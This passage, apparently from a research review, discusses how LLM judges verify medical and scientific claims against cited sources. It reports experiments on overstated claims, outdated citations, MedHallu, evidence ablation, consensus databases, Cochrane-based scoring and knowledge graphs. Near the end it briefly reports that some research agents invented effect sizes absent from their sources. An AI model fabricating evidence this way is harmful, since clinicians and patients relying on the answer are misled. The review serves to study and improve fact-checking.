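Splitting a claim doesn't help when the evidence is weak instead of incomplete. Med-V1's prompt defines +1 as "indirect or tentative support", which would fit a small pilot study that hints at a benefit. A score of +1 can therefore mean strong evidence for half of a claim or weak evidence for all of it, and merging the five scores into three labels counts both as support. A developer who keeps the five-point score can apply a stricter check by counting +1 as "not enough information" instead. *Verifiable by Construction* keeps "partially supported" as a separate verdict and has the judge describe how the passage falls short.

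### Claims that go further than the source

An article can be on the right subject and still be too weak to support the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an answer that claims a drug causes a side effect when its source reports only an association. In another case, an answer uses a trial in children with prolonged seizures as evidence about patients of all ages.

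One set of 198 tests pairs each passage with two versions of a claim. The passage supports the first version, while the second goes slightly too far in one respect: cause, certainty, scope, time or numbers. For example, a passage puts the number of people infected by one Ebola patient at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim puts it at exactly 2.0. A judge fails a test if it scores the stronger version at least as high as the supported one.

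Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of the tests when asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% when asked whether it justified the full strength of the claim. Naming the five respects in the prompt did not change the failure rate, so the improvement seems to come from the general instruction.

Wang and colleagues chose passages where overstatement was easy to create, and a judge also failed if it rejected both versions, so the 47.2% does not measure how often these judges accept bad claims in practice. But the gain from a small change in wording suggests that many judges apply a looser standard for "supports" than a doctor would want.

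Tests like these need careful checking, because an altered claim or citation may still be acceptable. Wang and colleagues had two people review each of 433 candidates, and rejected 150. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) used altered citations to test models on US court documents. Human annotators agreed in only 84% to 88% of cases that the altered citation no longer fitted, so some errors the models appeared to miss may not have been errors.

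### Right flag, wrong reason

A judge can also flag a bad citation without noticing what is wrong with it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges could tell that a newer document had replaced the cited one. They used 48 internet standards, for which the publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. A judge got credit only if it gave the replacement as its reason for flagging the citation.

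In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation and objected to all 24 outdated ones, but gave the right reason for just 11. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations when it could read both the old document and its replacement. But it also flagged 43 of 48 citations to the same old documents in answers about a date before the replacement existed, when those citations were still correct, so its high catch rate came mostly from objecting to old documents.

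In the main test, the judges could read the abstracts of both documents, and some also received a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed those outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to those documents each judge caught.

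| Judge | Abstracts only | Abstracts and faulty record | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the faulty record than with no record, and they made no comment on most of the citations they missed. A medical checker that consults a list of retracted papers or withdrawn guidelines could fail the same way if the list has gaps, although new medical guidelines may differ more from the versions they replace than new internet standards do.

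The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the faulty record, GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged none of the 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the warning, it wrongly flagged eight, as many as with no record.

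## Experiments that add or remove the source

The most direct way to measure what a source adds is to run the same judge on the same items with and without the source in the prompt. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,000 medical questions, each with a true answer and a false one.

The questions come from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed abstracts. Each abstract's conclusion serves as the true answer, and the rest is the source. Given the question, the true answer and the source, Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, wrote a false answer about as long as the true one. The judge received the question and one answer, and returned 1 if it rated the answer false and 0 otherwise.

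### Results with and without the abstract

The table gives F1 for catching false answers.

| Judge | Without the source | With the source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | +0.140 |
| Nine other general models, average | 0.533 | 0.784 | +0.251 |
| Four medically tuned models, average | 0.522 | 0.660 | +0.138 |
| Llama3-Med42 8B, the medical model that gained most | 0.416 | 0.797 | +0.381 |
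| OpenBioLLM 8B, the only model that got worse | 0.484 | 0.424 | −0.060 |

These are the published averages. The nine general models' individual scores actually average 0.554 and 0.789, which would make the gain 0.235.

If half of the answers were false, a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.667, and most of these models scored lower than that without the source. Their usual mistake was to accept false answers. Based on its precision and F1, GPT-4o mini caught about 50% of the false answers without the source and 86% with it, while the share of true answers it wrongly flagged changed little, from about 15% to 19%. With the source, GPT-4o caught more false answers and wrongly flagged fewer true ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from about 0.73 to 0.88.

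Pandit and colleagues also let the judges answer "not sure". The percentages in this table are the share of questions on which the judge still gave a definite verdict.

| Judge | No source, must answer | No source, may be unsure | Source, must answer | Source, may be unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.795 (34%) | 0.877 | 0.849 (95%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.619 | 0.762 (28%) | 0.852 | 0.888 (87%) |
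| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.666 (98%) | 0.841 | 0.836 (100%) |

Without the source, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 14B declined to answer about two thirds of the questions or more, whereas the judges in *Cherry-pick Override* rarely used their neutral verdict. Even on the third of the questions it answered, GPT-4o did worse than it did on all the questions with the source. GPT-4o mini and most of the medical models almost never declined, so the option to decline is useful only with some judges.

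### How the design affects the gain

The false answers in MedHallu were selected for looking factual, so they are not a random sample of mistakes. Pandit and colleagues showed each candidate alongside the true answer to GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, without the source, and asked which looked more factual. They kept a false answer if it fooled at least one of the three models. Otherwise, Qwen2.5 14B wrote another. If every attempt failed, they used the candidate most similar to the true answer.

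This filter selects for mistakes that are hard to catch without the source, so it lowers the source-free score. All three models also served as judges in the main experiment, where they assessed answers that the filter had kept partly because these models had misjudged them.

The difficulty levels give some idea of how much this matters. "Hard" answers fooled all three models, "medium" ones fooled two, and "easy" ones fooled one, or none if they came from the last resort.

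| Difficulty | GPT-4o without and with the source | Nine other general models without and with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.844 to 0.947 | 0.674 to 0.864 |
| Medium | 0.758 to 0.880 | 0.517 to 0.781 |
| Hard | 0.625 to 0.811 | 0.412 to 0.716 |

GPT-4o was not one of the three filter models, so its result on the easy answers is probably the least distorted. Adding the source raised its score by 0.103 on the easy answers and 0.186 on the hard ones. The gain on easy answers was smaller partly because there was less room to improve. The source removed about two thirds of GPT-4o's shortfall from a perfect score on easy answers, and half on hard ones.

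The choice of source raises the score with a reference, because the judge always received the abstract whose conclusion was the true answer. The test included no failed searches or articles on slightly different groups of patients, so its sources were more reliable than a chatbot's citations usually are.

The abstract also determines which answer counts as true. One question asks whether vision loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. According to the abstract, older people who lost sight in their good eye could recover some vision in the weak one. The "false" answer is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood, which is close to what doctors long taught, so a judge with ordinary medical knowledge could reasonably accept it.

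Some "false" answers may contain no false statement, because Pandit and colleagues count incomplete answers as false. Their example is "Penicillin kills bacteria" as a reply to how penicillin treats strep throat. A judge could miss such cases because it applies a different standard of completeness, although the prompt lists incompleteness among the faults to look for.

Given these objections, a gain of about 0.1 in F1 seems a fair estimate for a model like GPT-4o when it has the right abstract. Weaker models probably gain more, perhaps 0.15 to 0.2. The easy answers do not remove the advantage of having the ideal source, so the gain in practice could be even smaller.

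### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this comparison with a 2026 model. *CareGuardAI* (2026) tested a hallucination detector on 200 MedHallu samples and reported an F1 of 0.785, but did not compare results with and without the source.

The nearest substitute uses claims from outside medicine. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt under three conditions. The claims came from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web, and ClimateCheck, which contains social-media posts about the climate with evidence from scientific abstracts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

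| What Opus 4.8 read | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 51 right (81%) | 38 right (69%) |
| The claim and texts from a simple word-matching search | 24 right (38%) | 33 right (60%) |
| The claim and the evidence that annotators had chosen | 55 right (87%) | 39 right (71%) |

The right evidence corrected a net four verdicts in one set and one in the other. These gains are close to the five points that Usmanova and colleagues say label errors alone could explain. Opus 4.8 evidently had enough background knowledge to judge most of the claims without the evidence, though some labels may also be easy to guess from the wording. On ClimateCheck, a simple classifier given only the claim's wording was right 60% of the time, compared with 35% for random guesses.

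Poor search results lowered accuracy far more than good evidence raised it. Part of the fall probably came from the prompt, which offered "not enough information" as a verdict. A judge that gives this verdict on an irrelevant text has assessed the text correctly, but is marked wrong if the claim is labelled true or false. Letting Opus 4.8 ask for a second search raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC only to 48% and lowered it slightly on ClimateCheck.

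The benefit of a search also depends on what the judge already knows. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), a small model, Phi-4-mini, scored claims from nine data sets. Search raised its average area under the precision-recall curve from 69.1 to 76.5. This measure is higher when the model's scores separate true claims from false ones better. On PopQA, which covers little-known subjects, the result rose from 63 to 78, but on a set of claims about cities it fell from 96 to 95. By analogy, a search should help more with a rare disease or a new trial than with the standard treatment for a heart attack.

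### What a judge cannot know without the source

Some errors are impossible to detect from the answer alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The same judge caught the error when its prompt included the passages.

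If the passages had contained nothing about cost, the same reply would have been correct. A judge without the passages has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. If the two cases are equally likely, it will be right half the time on average, however capable it is.

Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let *A* be whether the answer is acceptable, *X* what the judge reads, and *V* its verdict. *I*(*A*; *V*) is the amount of information that the verdict carries about *A*. If the judge works only from *X*, then

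*I*(*A*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*).

More reasoning can make better use of *X*, but it cannot add information that *X* lacks. If the judge also reads a source *S*, the information available becomes

*I*(*A*; *X*, *S*) = *I*(*A*; *X*) + *I*(*A*; *S* | *X*).

The last term is the information the source adds to that in *X*, and it is never negative. An ideal judge therefore never does worse with a source than without one, because it can ignore a source that doesn't help.

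A real judge differs in two ways. It may misuse the source, as Opus 4.8 perhaps did with the poor search results. It also has information about *A* from its training. This is little help in judging what three particular passages contain, but it may be enough to recognise a dangerous dose. The argument is therefore strongest for attribution and weaker for factuality.

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on LLM-AggreFact, which pairs claims with documents and has human labels for whether the document supports the claim. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 100 claims from each of its 11 parts. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus cost about 17 times as much as Gemini for input and 10 times as much for output, but Opus without the document was less accurate than Gemini with it.

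Adding the document helped on all 11 parts. In other tests it made little difference. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 when it checked replies in a dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 when it checked summaries of long documents. Gemini may have had trouble finding the relevant passage in a long text.

The missing source also matters when software acts on the verdict. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 300 factual questions using a judge model's criticisms. With Haiku as the judge, the share of correct answers rose by 15.7 percentage points when Haiku had the source and fell by 7.3 points when it had only the question and answer. With Gemini as the judge, the share rose by only 1.3 points with the source and fell by 3.7 points without it.

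All three authors work at the company Hosho, and most of their seven data sets are not medical. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before the experiments and tested 81. Of these, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failed predictions used information theory to predict the size of an effect, while the main comparisons between judges with and without the source mostly met their thresholds. Kumar and colleagues report every failure but kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when the predictions were made.

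### Wrong documents, extra references and short extracts

Some additions to the prompt make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini check 632 sentences from news summaries, with or without the original article and a correct summary written by a person.

| What Gemini read besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
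| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Here the article helped only by reducing false alarms, whereas the abstracts in MedHallu helped reveal more errors. Gemini's instructions listed the kinds of error to look for, which may have led it to flag too many statements when it had no article to check them against.

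Giving Gemini the reference summary along with the article brought back most of the false alarms. A good summary leaves out many true details, so a correct sentence may have no match in the reference. Gemini seems to have treated such sentences as errors even when the article supported them. Two more runs gave nearly the same results.

On questions with one right answer, the reference had the opposite effect. Gemini judged 500 pairs of right and wrong answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without help, 0.852 with a source text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference answer to the source text raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Krumdick and colleagues also found large gains with expert answers to unambiguous questions. Medical questions with several good answers are probably more like the summaries.

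Checking an answer against the wrong document can be worse than checking it without one. Kumar and colleagues took answers from RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot replies in which people marked the errors, and replaced each answer's source with one from another item.

| Source | Marked errors found | False complaints per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
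| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

The wrong source seems to have made Gemini flag more text in general, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. A citation checker that retrieves the wrong article could therefore appear to catch more errors while rejecting many more good claims.

The share of errors found in this test is uncertain because another language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger sample from the same collection, the right source produced a gain of 26 percentage points when scored this way, but a slight loss when scored by a stricter method based on quoted text. The LLM-AggreFact results don't have this problem because the judge's verdict can be compared directly with a label.

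The judge may not need the whole source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. With this extract, Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors, or 98% of what it found with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer, so the result did not meet the criterion set in advance.

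Gemini still found 87.0% of the errors when it received everything except those sentences, so the 98% is less impressive than it sounds. But its false complaints nearly tripled, so the low number of false complaints with the extract is better evidence in the extract's favor. A medical extract could still omit something important, such as a sentence in the methods section that limits a result to children.

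Asking Gemini for evidence also helped. When it received numbered source sentences and had to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88, though the share of errors it found also fell by half a percentage point. In a separate test on long summaries, Gemini was less accurate when it restated the source before judging, although most of the restatements were faithful.

### Whether the judge uses the source

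A judge may receive a source and still answer from memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They deleted the sentences a judge had cited, then asked it again, up to four times. If the evidence is gone, the verdict should change to "not enough information".

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each judge kept on SciFact claims labelled as supported or contradicted. A lower figure is better because the labels are based on the full abstract.

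| Judge | After the first deletion | After the fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on Wikipedia articles with the evidence removed | 8% | 0% |

The SciFact results give only limited support to Deng and colleagues' conclusion that ready-made models rely more on their own knowledge than on the evidence. An abstract often reports a finding more than once, so a judge may reasonably keep its verdict after the first deletion. After the fourth, the three ready-made judges had almost entirely stopped taking a side. On claims about general facts from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini kept 22% of its accuracy after the last deletion and Llama kept 32%, which looks more like reliance on memory.

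The model with ordinary fine-tuning failed most clearly. It was 90% accurate on the full abstracts, so it would have scored well on a normal test, but it rarely detected when the evidence had been removed. Its training data had included only claims with evidence, and none labelled "not enough information". Adding examples with the evidence removed fixed this and barely changed accuracy, which was 89%. All these models are small or old, but the same test would work on a current judge.

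### When the source defines the right verdict

The main difficulty with these experiments is how the labels are defined. In LLM-AggreFact, a claim is labeled right if the paired document supports it, so a judge that sees only the claim cannot be expected to reproduce the label. Part of the gain from adding the document therefore follows from this definition.

Even a judge that correctly identified every medical claim as true or false would do badly on such labels. In an invented set of 1,000 claims, half are supported by their documents and half are not. All the supported claims are true, and so are 60% of the unsupported ones, because a document can omit a true fact. The judge would pass all 500 supported claims but flag only the 200 unsupported claims that are false. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.70, lower than any of Kumar and colleagues' three judges achieved with the document.

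In general, if *u* is the share of unsupported claims that are true anyway, the perfect judge's balanced accuracy is 1 − *u*/2. LLM-AggreFact has no separate labels for truth, so *u* is unknown, and so is how much of the gain of about 0.2 comes from the definition.

Usmanova and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on SciFact with and without search results. With only the claim, the model had an F1 of 0.64 on supported claims and 0.13 on those labelled "not enough information". With search results, the first figure fell to 0.43 and the second rose to 0.53. These changes largely offset each other, so overall accuracy barely moved, from 47.0% to 47.3%. Replacing the search results with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. Some of that gain must also come from how the labels are defined, since whether there is "enough information" depends on the abstract.

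This objection applies less to the question-answering test, in which the source text raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852. Each question had one right answer, which a judge with enough knowledge could have recognised without the text. MedHallu is in between, because many of its true answers are established facts but others, like the one about amblyopia, are the conclusions of a single study. Labels based on the consensus of many studies would test factuality more fairly, because a judge could not get them right merely by agreeing with the article in its prompt.

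## When one cited paper differs from the wider evidence

A claim can match its cited source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (Wang, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) quotes a published abstract that compares vaccination rates with the number of children who have autism or a speech or language impairment, and reports that a 1% increase in vaccination was associated with 680 more such children. A chatbot could write that childhood vaccination is linked to autism, cite this article and pass a citation check, but studies that followed hundreds of thousands of individual children have found no link.

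A citation check can also flag a true claim. For example, an answer might correctly say that an adult with a suspected heart attack should usually chew aspirin, but cite an article about aspirin and bowel cancer.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | The check passes it, correctly | The check passes it, and only other evidence can reveal the error |
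| The source does not support it | The check flags it, and the remedy is a better citation | The check flags it but cannot show that it is false |

### How a supported claim can be false

Some studies are wrong by chance. Suppose a drug has no effect and 20 teams each run a trial, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The probability that at least one trial finds a significant effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a chatbot cites only that trial, the citation is accurate, and a judge given only the cited article can't take the other 19 into account. Small studies add to the problem because their results vary more. Selective citation can mislead even when every study is sound. For the aprotinin claim, the verdict depended on which of two articles the answer cited.

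Other sources were reasonable when they appeared but are now out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives the example of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 Cochrane review called for larger and better trials to determine whether this worked. The 2019 version concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria are a concern. An answer that cites the 2011 review to say the benefit is unknown is fully supported by its source, even though it is out of date.

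A journal can also retract an article, or withdraw it after publication. Copies often stay online, and their text still supports the same claims. A retracted finding is not always false, since journals also retract articles for plagiarism or duplicate publication. But if the article was retracted because its data were unreliable, the claim needs other evidence.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation to the passage to the reliability of the source. Each of the available experiments tests part of this chain.

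### Claims that experts have kept or rejected

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the right verdict depends on the literature as a whole. Its data set, ProClaim-eval, has 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases. Three cover molecular biology, one covers planets outside the solar system, and one covers atomic nuclei.

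The labels come from experts' decisions. A claim from ConnectomeDB, which lists signals between cells, counts as supported if the curators added it in 2025 with at least two supporting papers. It counts as refuted if they removed it, perhaps because a journal had retracted the paper or because the interaction occurs inside a cell. The planet claims include eight planets that astronomers announced and later refuted. In SIGNOR, a database of protein interactions, about half of the refuted claims are true statements with the effect reversed, such as "activates" instead of "inhibits".

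Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers matched the label on 60.3% of the 406 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB when it was given one abstract that experts had linked to the claim, and on 52.2% when it was given five abstracts from a search. With no text, they matched on about 55% (63% of the 101 SIGNOR claims and 53% of the 305 ConnectomeDB claims). Compared with giving no text, the expert-linked abstract raised agreement by only about five percentage points, and the search results lowered it by about three.

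An abstract may omit the interaction, which might appear only in the full article, so the 60.3% doesn't mean that four in ten abstracts were misleading. These figures also count abstentions as disagreement. The published rates imply that Sonnet abstained on about 25% of the 406 claims when it had no text and about 12% when it had five abstracts. When it took a side, it was right about 74% of the time without a text and 59% with the abstracts. A user who prefers no verdict to a wrong one would therefore see a much larger loss from the search.

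The next table gives agreement on each part of the data set. ProClaim is Ai and colleagues' own system, which searches repeatedly and uses Sonnet as its main model.

| Database | Supported / refuted claims | Sonnet 4.6: no text | Sonnet 4.6: five abstracts | Gemini 2.5 Flash: no text | Gemini 2.5 Flash: five abstracts | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNOR (proteins) | 38 / 63 | 63% | 66% | 59% | 64% | 80% |
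| ConnectomeDB (cell signals) | 184 / 121 | 53% | 48% | 57% | 51% | 78% |
| ExTRI (gene regulation) | 49 / 76 | 21% | 60% | 23% | 62% | 72% |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | 55 / 47 | 7% | 36% | 46% | 38% | 66% |
| NUBASE (atomic nuclei) | 77 / 8 | 5% | 13% | 31% | 18% | 52% |

The last three rows understate the models' own knowledge because Ai and colleagues removed claims from these sets if a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, answered them correctly in five out of five attempts without a search. They applied the same filter to the supported claims in SIGNOR, so the 55% may be a little low too. But the filter explains only part of Sonnet's very low scores. It removed 7 of 84 supported candidates from NUBASE, where Sonnet abstained on 95% of the remaining claims.

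### Why five abstracts could be worse than none

The models did worse with five abstracts than with no text in four of the ten comparisons in the table: both models on ConnectomeDB, and Gemini on the planets and the nuclei. Ai and colleagues attribute the poor results on the 406 claims to judges treating a lack of explicit support as refutation.

The prompt encouraged this by defining "refute" to include cases where a thorough search finds nothing that substantiates the claim, on the principle that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. Five abstracts are hardly a thorough search, but a judge that sees nothing else cannot easily tell how much is missing. The definition also combines two verdicts that are usually separate, "contradict" and "not enough information". That may suit a database curator who only needs to decide whether to keep an entry, but a patient would want to know whether studies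 show that a treatment fails or the search found no studies of it.

Answering "refute" too often can make a model appear to improve when most claims are false. On SIGNOR, where answering "refute" every time would have scored 62%, Sonnet's agreement rose from 63% to 66% with the five abstracts, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57. On NUBASE, where 91% of the claims are true, answering "refute" too often lowers the score a lot.

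### What repeated search adds

Repeated search can find what the first search missed. ProClaim searches for papers and uses a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to extract the facts that bear on the claim. It stores each fact in a file with its source and a label: support, refute or neutral. A small classifier then scores whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is below 0.8, ProClaim looks for gaps and searches again. It checks sufficiency at most four times.

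By the published rates, ProClaim agreed with the labels on about 79% of the 406 claims. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents that also ran on Sonnet in this test, reached about 76% and 77% with the same search tools. ReAct, a simpler loop of searching and reasoning, reached about 72%. All four did far better than Sonnet with one expert-chosen abstract. FIRE also searched more than once but reached only about 56%, so repeated searching was not enough by itself.

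The form of the evidence also affected how often Sonnet agreed with the labels. In a test on 200 claims from all five databases, it agreed with 65% of the labels when it read the abstracts of the papers ProClaim had found, 70% when it read full texts where available, and 77% when it read the extracted facts. A list of short findings, each marked for or against, may make disagreement between papers easier to see.

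To achieve these gains, ProClaim's main model processed more than 600,000 tokens (word fragments) of input per claim on SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB, compared with about 2,000 for the five abstracts. The labels represent expert consensus better than a single abstract does, but they can lag behind the literature if the curators haven't updated an entry.

### Weighing studies that disagree

A model can find all the relevant studies and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models without the search step. They took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers used, as full texts or abstracts. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer that the effect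 was uncertain or the data insufficient.

DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer as the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did about as well. Models were more accurate when a larger share of the individual studies agreed with the review, and when the reviewers were more certain of the evidence. According to Polzak and colleagues, every model lacked the experts' scepticism towards weak studies.

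The link with agreement between studies is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 decided whether each study, read alone, led to the review's answer. A question with high agreement is therefore one that DeepSeek could answer from a single study. Current models are stronger than the ones tested, but the test is a good example of the difficulty. A reviewer who finds three small positive trials and one large negative one must decide how much weight to give each, and a simple majority would give the wrong answer if the small trials were badly run.

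More recent research agents have a similar weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible document containing a false claim could mislead them, even when the available records were enough to work out the right answer. Some agents reached the wrong conclusion after they had already retrieved the decisive counterevidence. Stronger verification recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance.

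A checker can at least show both sides. For each paper it retrieves, the system built by Wang, Foulds and colleagues asks a model whether the paper shows the claim to be true, and separately whether it shows the claim to be false. It repeats both questions in different words, reverses the answers to the second kind, and combines them. In one version,

support score = *α* × support share from the "true" questions + (1 − *α*) × support share from the "false" questions,

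where *α* sets the weight of each kind. If *α* is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.8. The user then sees the papers with the most confident verdicts for and against the claim. This guards against a model that tends to say yes to whatever it is asked. But the confidence comes from how consistently the model answers, so a clearly written bad study could score higher than a careful one with a hesitant conclusion. The vaccination abstract would probably do well.

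### Cochrane reviews as the reference

Using a systematic review as the reference avoids much of this problem, because its writers have already gathered and weighed the studies. Jung and colleagues, whose method of splitting answers into claims was described earlier, use Cochrane conclusions as references for 9,214 health questions. Models search for evidence and write a one-paragraph conclusion, and a judge compares each claim in that conclusion with the review.

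The judge keeps three verdicts apart: supported, contradicted and not supported. The precision score is

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted).

An answer with six supported claims, three unsupported and one contradicted would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 0.60 without the contradiction penalty. Recall uses the review's conclusions as the list of needed facts, and F1 combines recall with the first score.

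Since an unsupported claim may still be true, a low precision score alone does not show that an answer is mostly false.

Two doctors labelled 129 claims for precision and 119 for recall, spending about six minutes on each claim, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. The judge was GPT-5.4 mini.

| Who is compared | Precision labels: agreement | Precision labels: kappa | Recall labels: agreement | Recall labels: kappa |
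|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | 69.1% | 0.52 | 83.2% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and each doctor, average | 69.5% | 0.51 | 85.4% | 0.70 |

The judge agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. It did better against the settled labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.84 for precision and 0.87 for recall. These figures are probably slightly too high, since Jung and colleagues tried several models and prompts on the same labelled claims and kept the best. Only 19 of the 129 claims were contradictions, so the test provides less evidence about the judge's performance on contradictions, the verdict that matters most for safety.

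In the main experiment, Jung and colleagues blocked the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them, so the models had to draw their own conclusions from other sources. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1 of the original group, 0.34, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.41. When o3-deep-research could find the reviews, its F1 rose to 0.51. That gain suggests a checker should look for a systematic review before weighing the separate studies itself.

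Consumer tools' answers often contradicted the reviews, even though the tools could access them. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, had an F1 of 0.52, and the judge marked at least one claim as contradicted in 50.8% of its answers. That share was 56.3% for Google AI Overview and 59% for Google AI Mode.

Because a single contradiction is enough for an answer to be counted, the judge's false alarms matter. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, none of which contradicts the review, and the judge wrongly marks 3% of such claims as contradicted. If the errors are independent, 46% of these answers would still appear to contain a contradiction. In another test, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers and obtained an F1 of 0.95, which is somewhat reassuring. But copied text is easier to match than a paraphrase, so the true share of answers with contradictions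 could still be lower than reported.

Other evidence points to real errors. Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs of agents at work and found mistakes in drawing the conclusion in 18 of them and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents overstated very uncertain evidence, and some invented effect sizes that appeared in none of the texts they had retrieved.

### Checking claims against a medical knowledge graph

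A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a link labelled "treats" from a drug to a disease. It can combine the work of many experts without anyone writing a review for each question. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests fact-checking with such a graph, using a system called FAITH. The graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships.

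FAITH first has GPT-4o turn an answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough – is a symptom of – bronchiectasis". It then matches the subject and object to concepts in the graph, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" become the same thing, and finds the shortest path between them. For a direct link, the score is

*W* = *S* × *u*,

where *S* measures how similar the link's meaning is to the relation in the claim, and *u* is higher when the two types of relation tend to occur together in the graph. If the path passes through one other concept, the score becomes

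*W* = *S* ÷ (*e*^(100 × *PR*) ÷ *u*₁ + 1 ÷ *u*₂),

where *PR* measures how central that concept is in the graph, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the two links. Suppose *S* is 0.8 and every *u* is 1. A direct link scores 0.80. A path through an obscure concept, with a *PR* close to 0, scores 0.40. A path through a very central concept, with a *PR* of 0.01, scores only 0.22, because almost anything in medicine connects to a concept like "disease". The answer's score is the average over its claims and can range from −1 to 1.

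Twenty clinicians in Britain rated answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, compared with 0.08 for the word-matching measure BLEU. When clinicians picked out the most incorrect claim in an answer, it was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. These results are promising, but the sample was small, with at most 48 answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare FAITH with a current frontier model acting as a judge.

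The method works best for settled, simple facts. A claim with only a subject, a relation and an object has no obvious place for a dose or an exception, so "chew 300 mg of aspirin unless allergic" would lose its most important details. The score also relies on numerical representations of meaning to tell "indication" from "contraindication", and these often place opposites close together. FAITH leaves out any claim whose terms it cannot match, which may include claims about new drugs.

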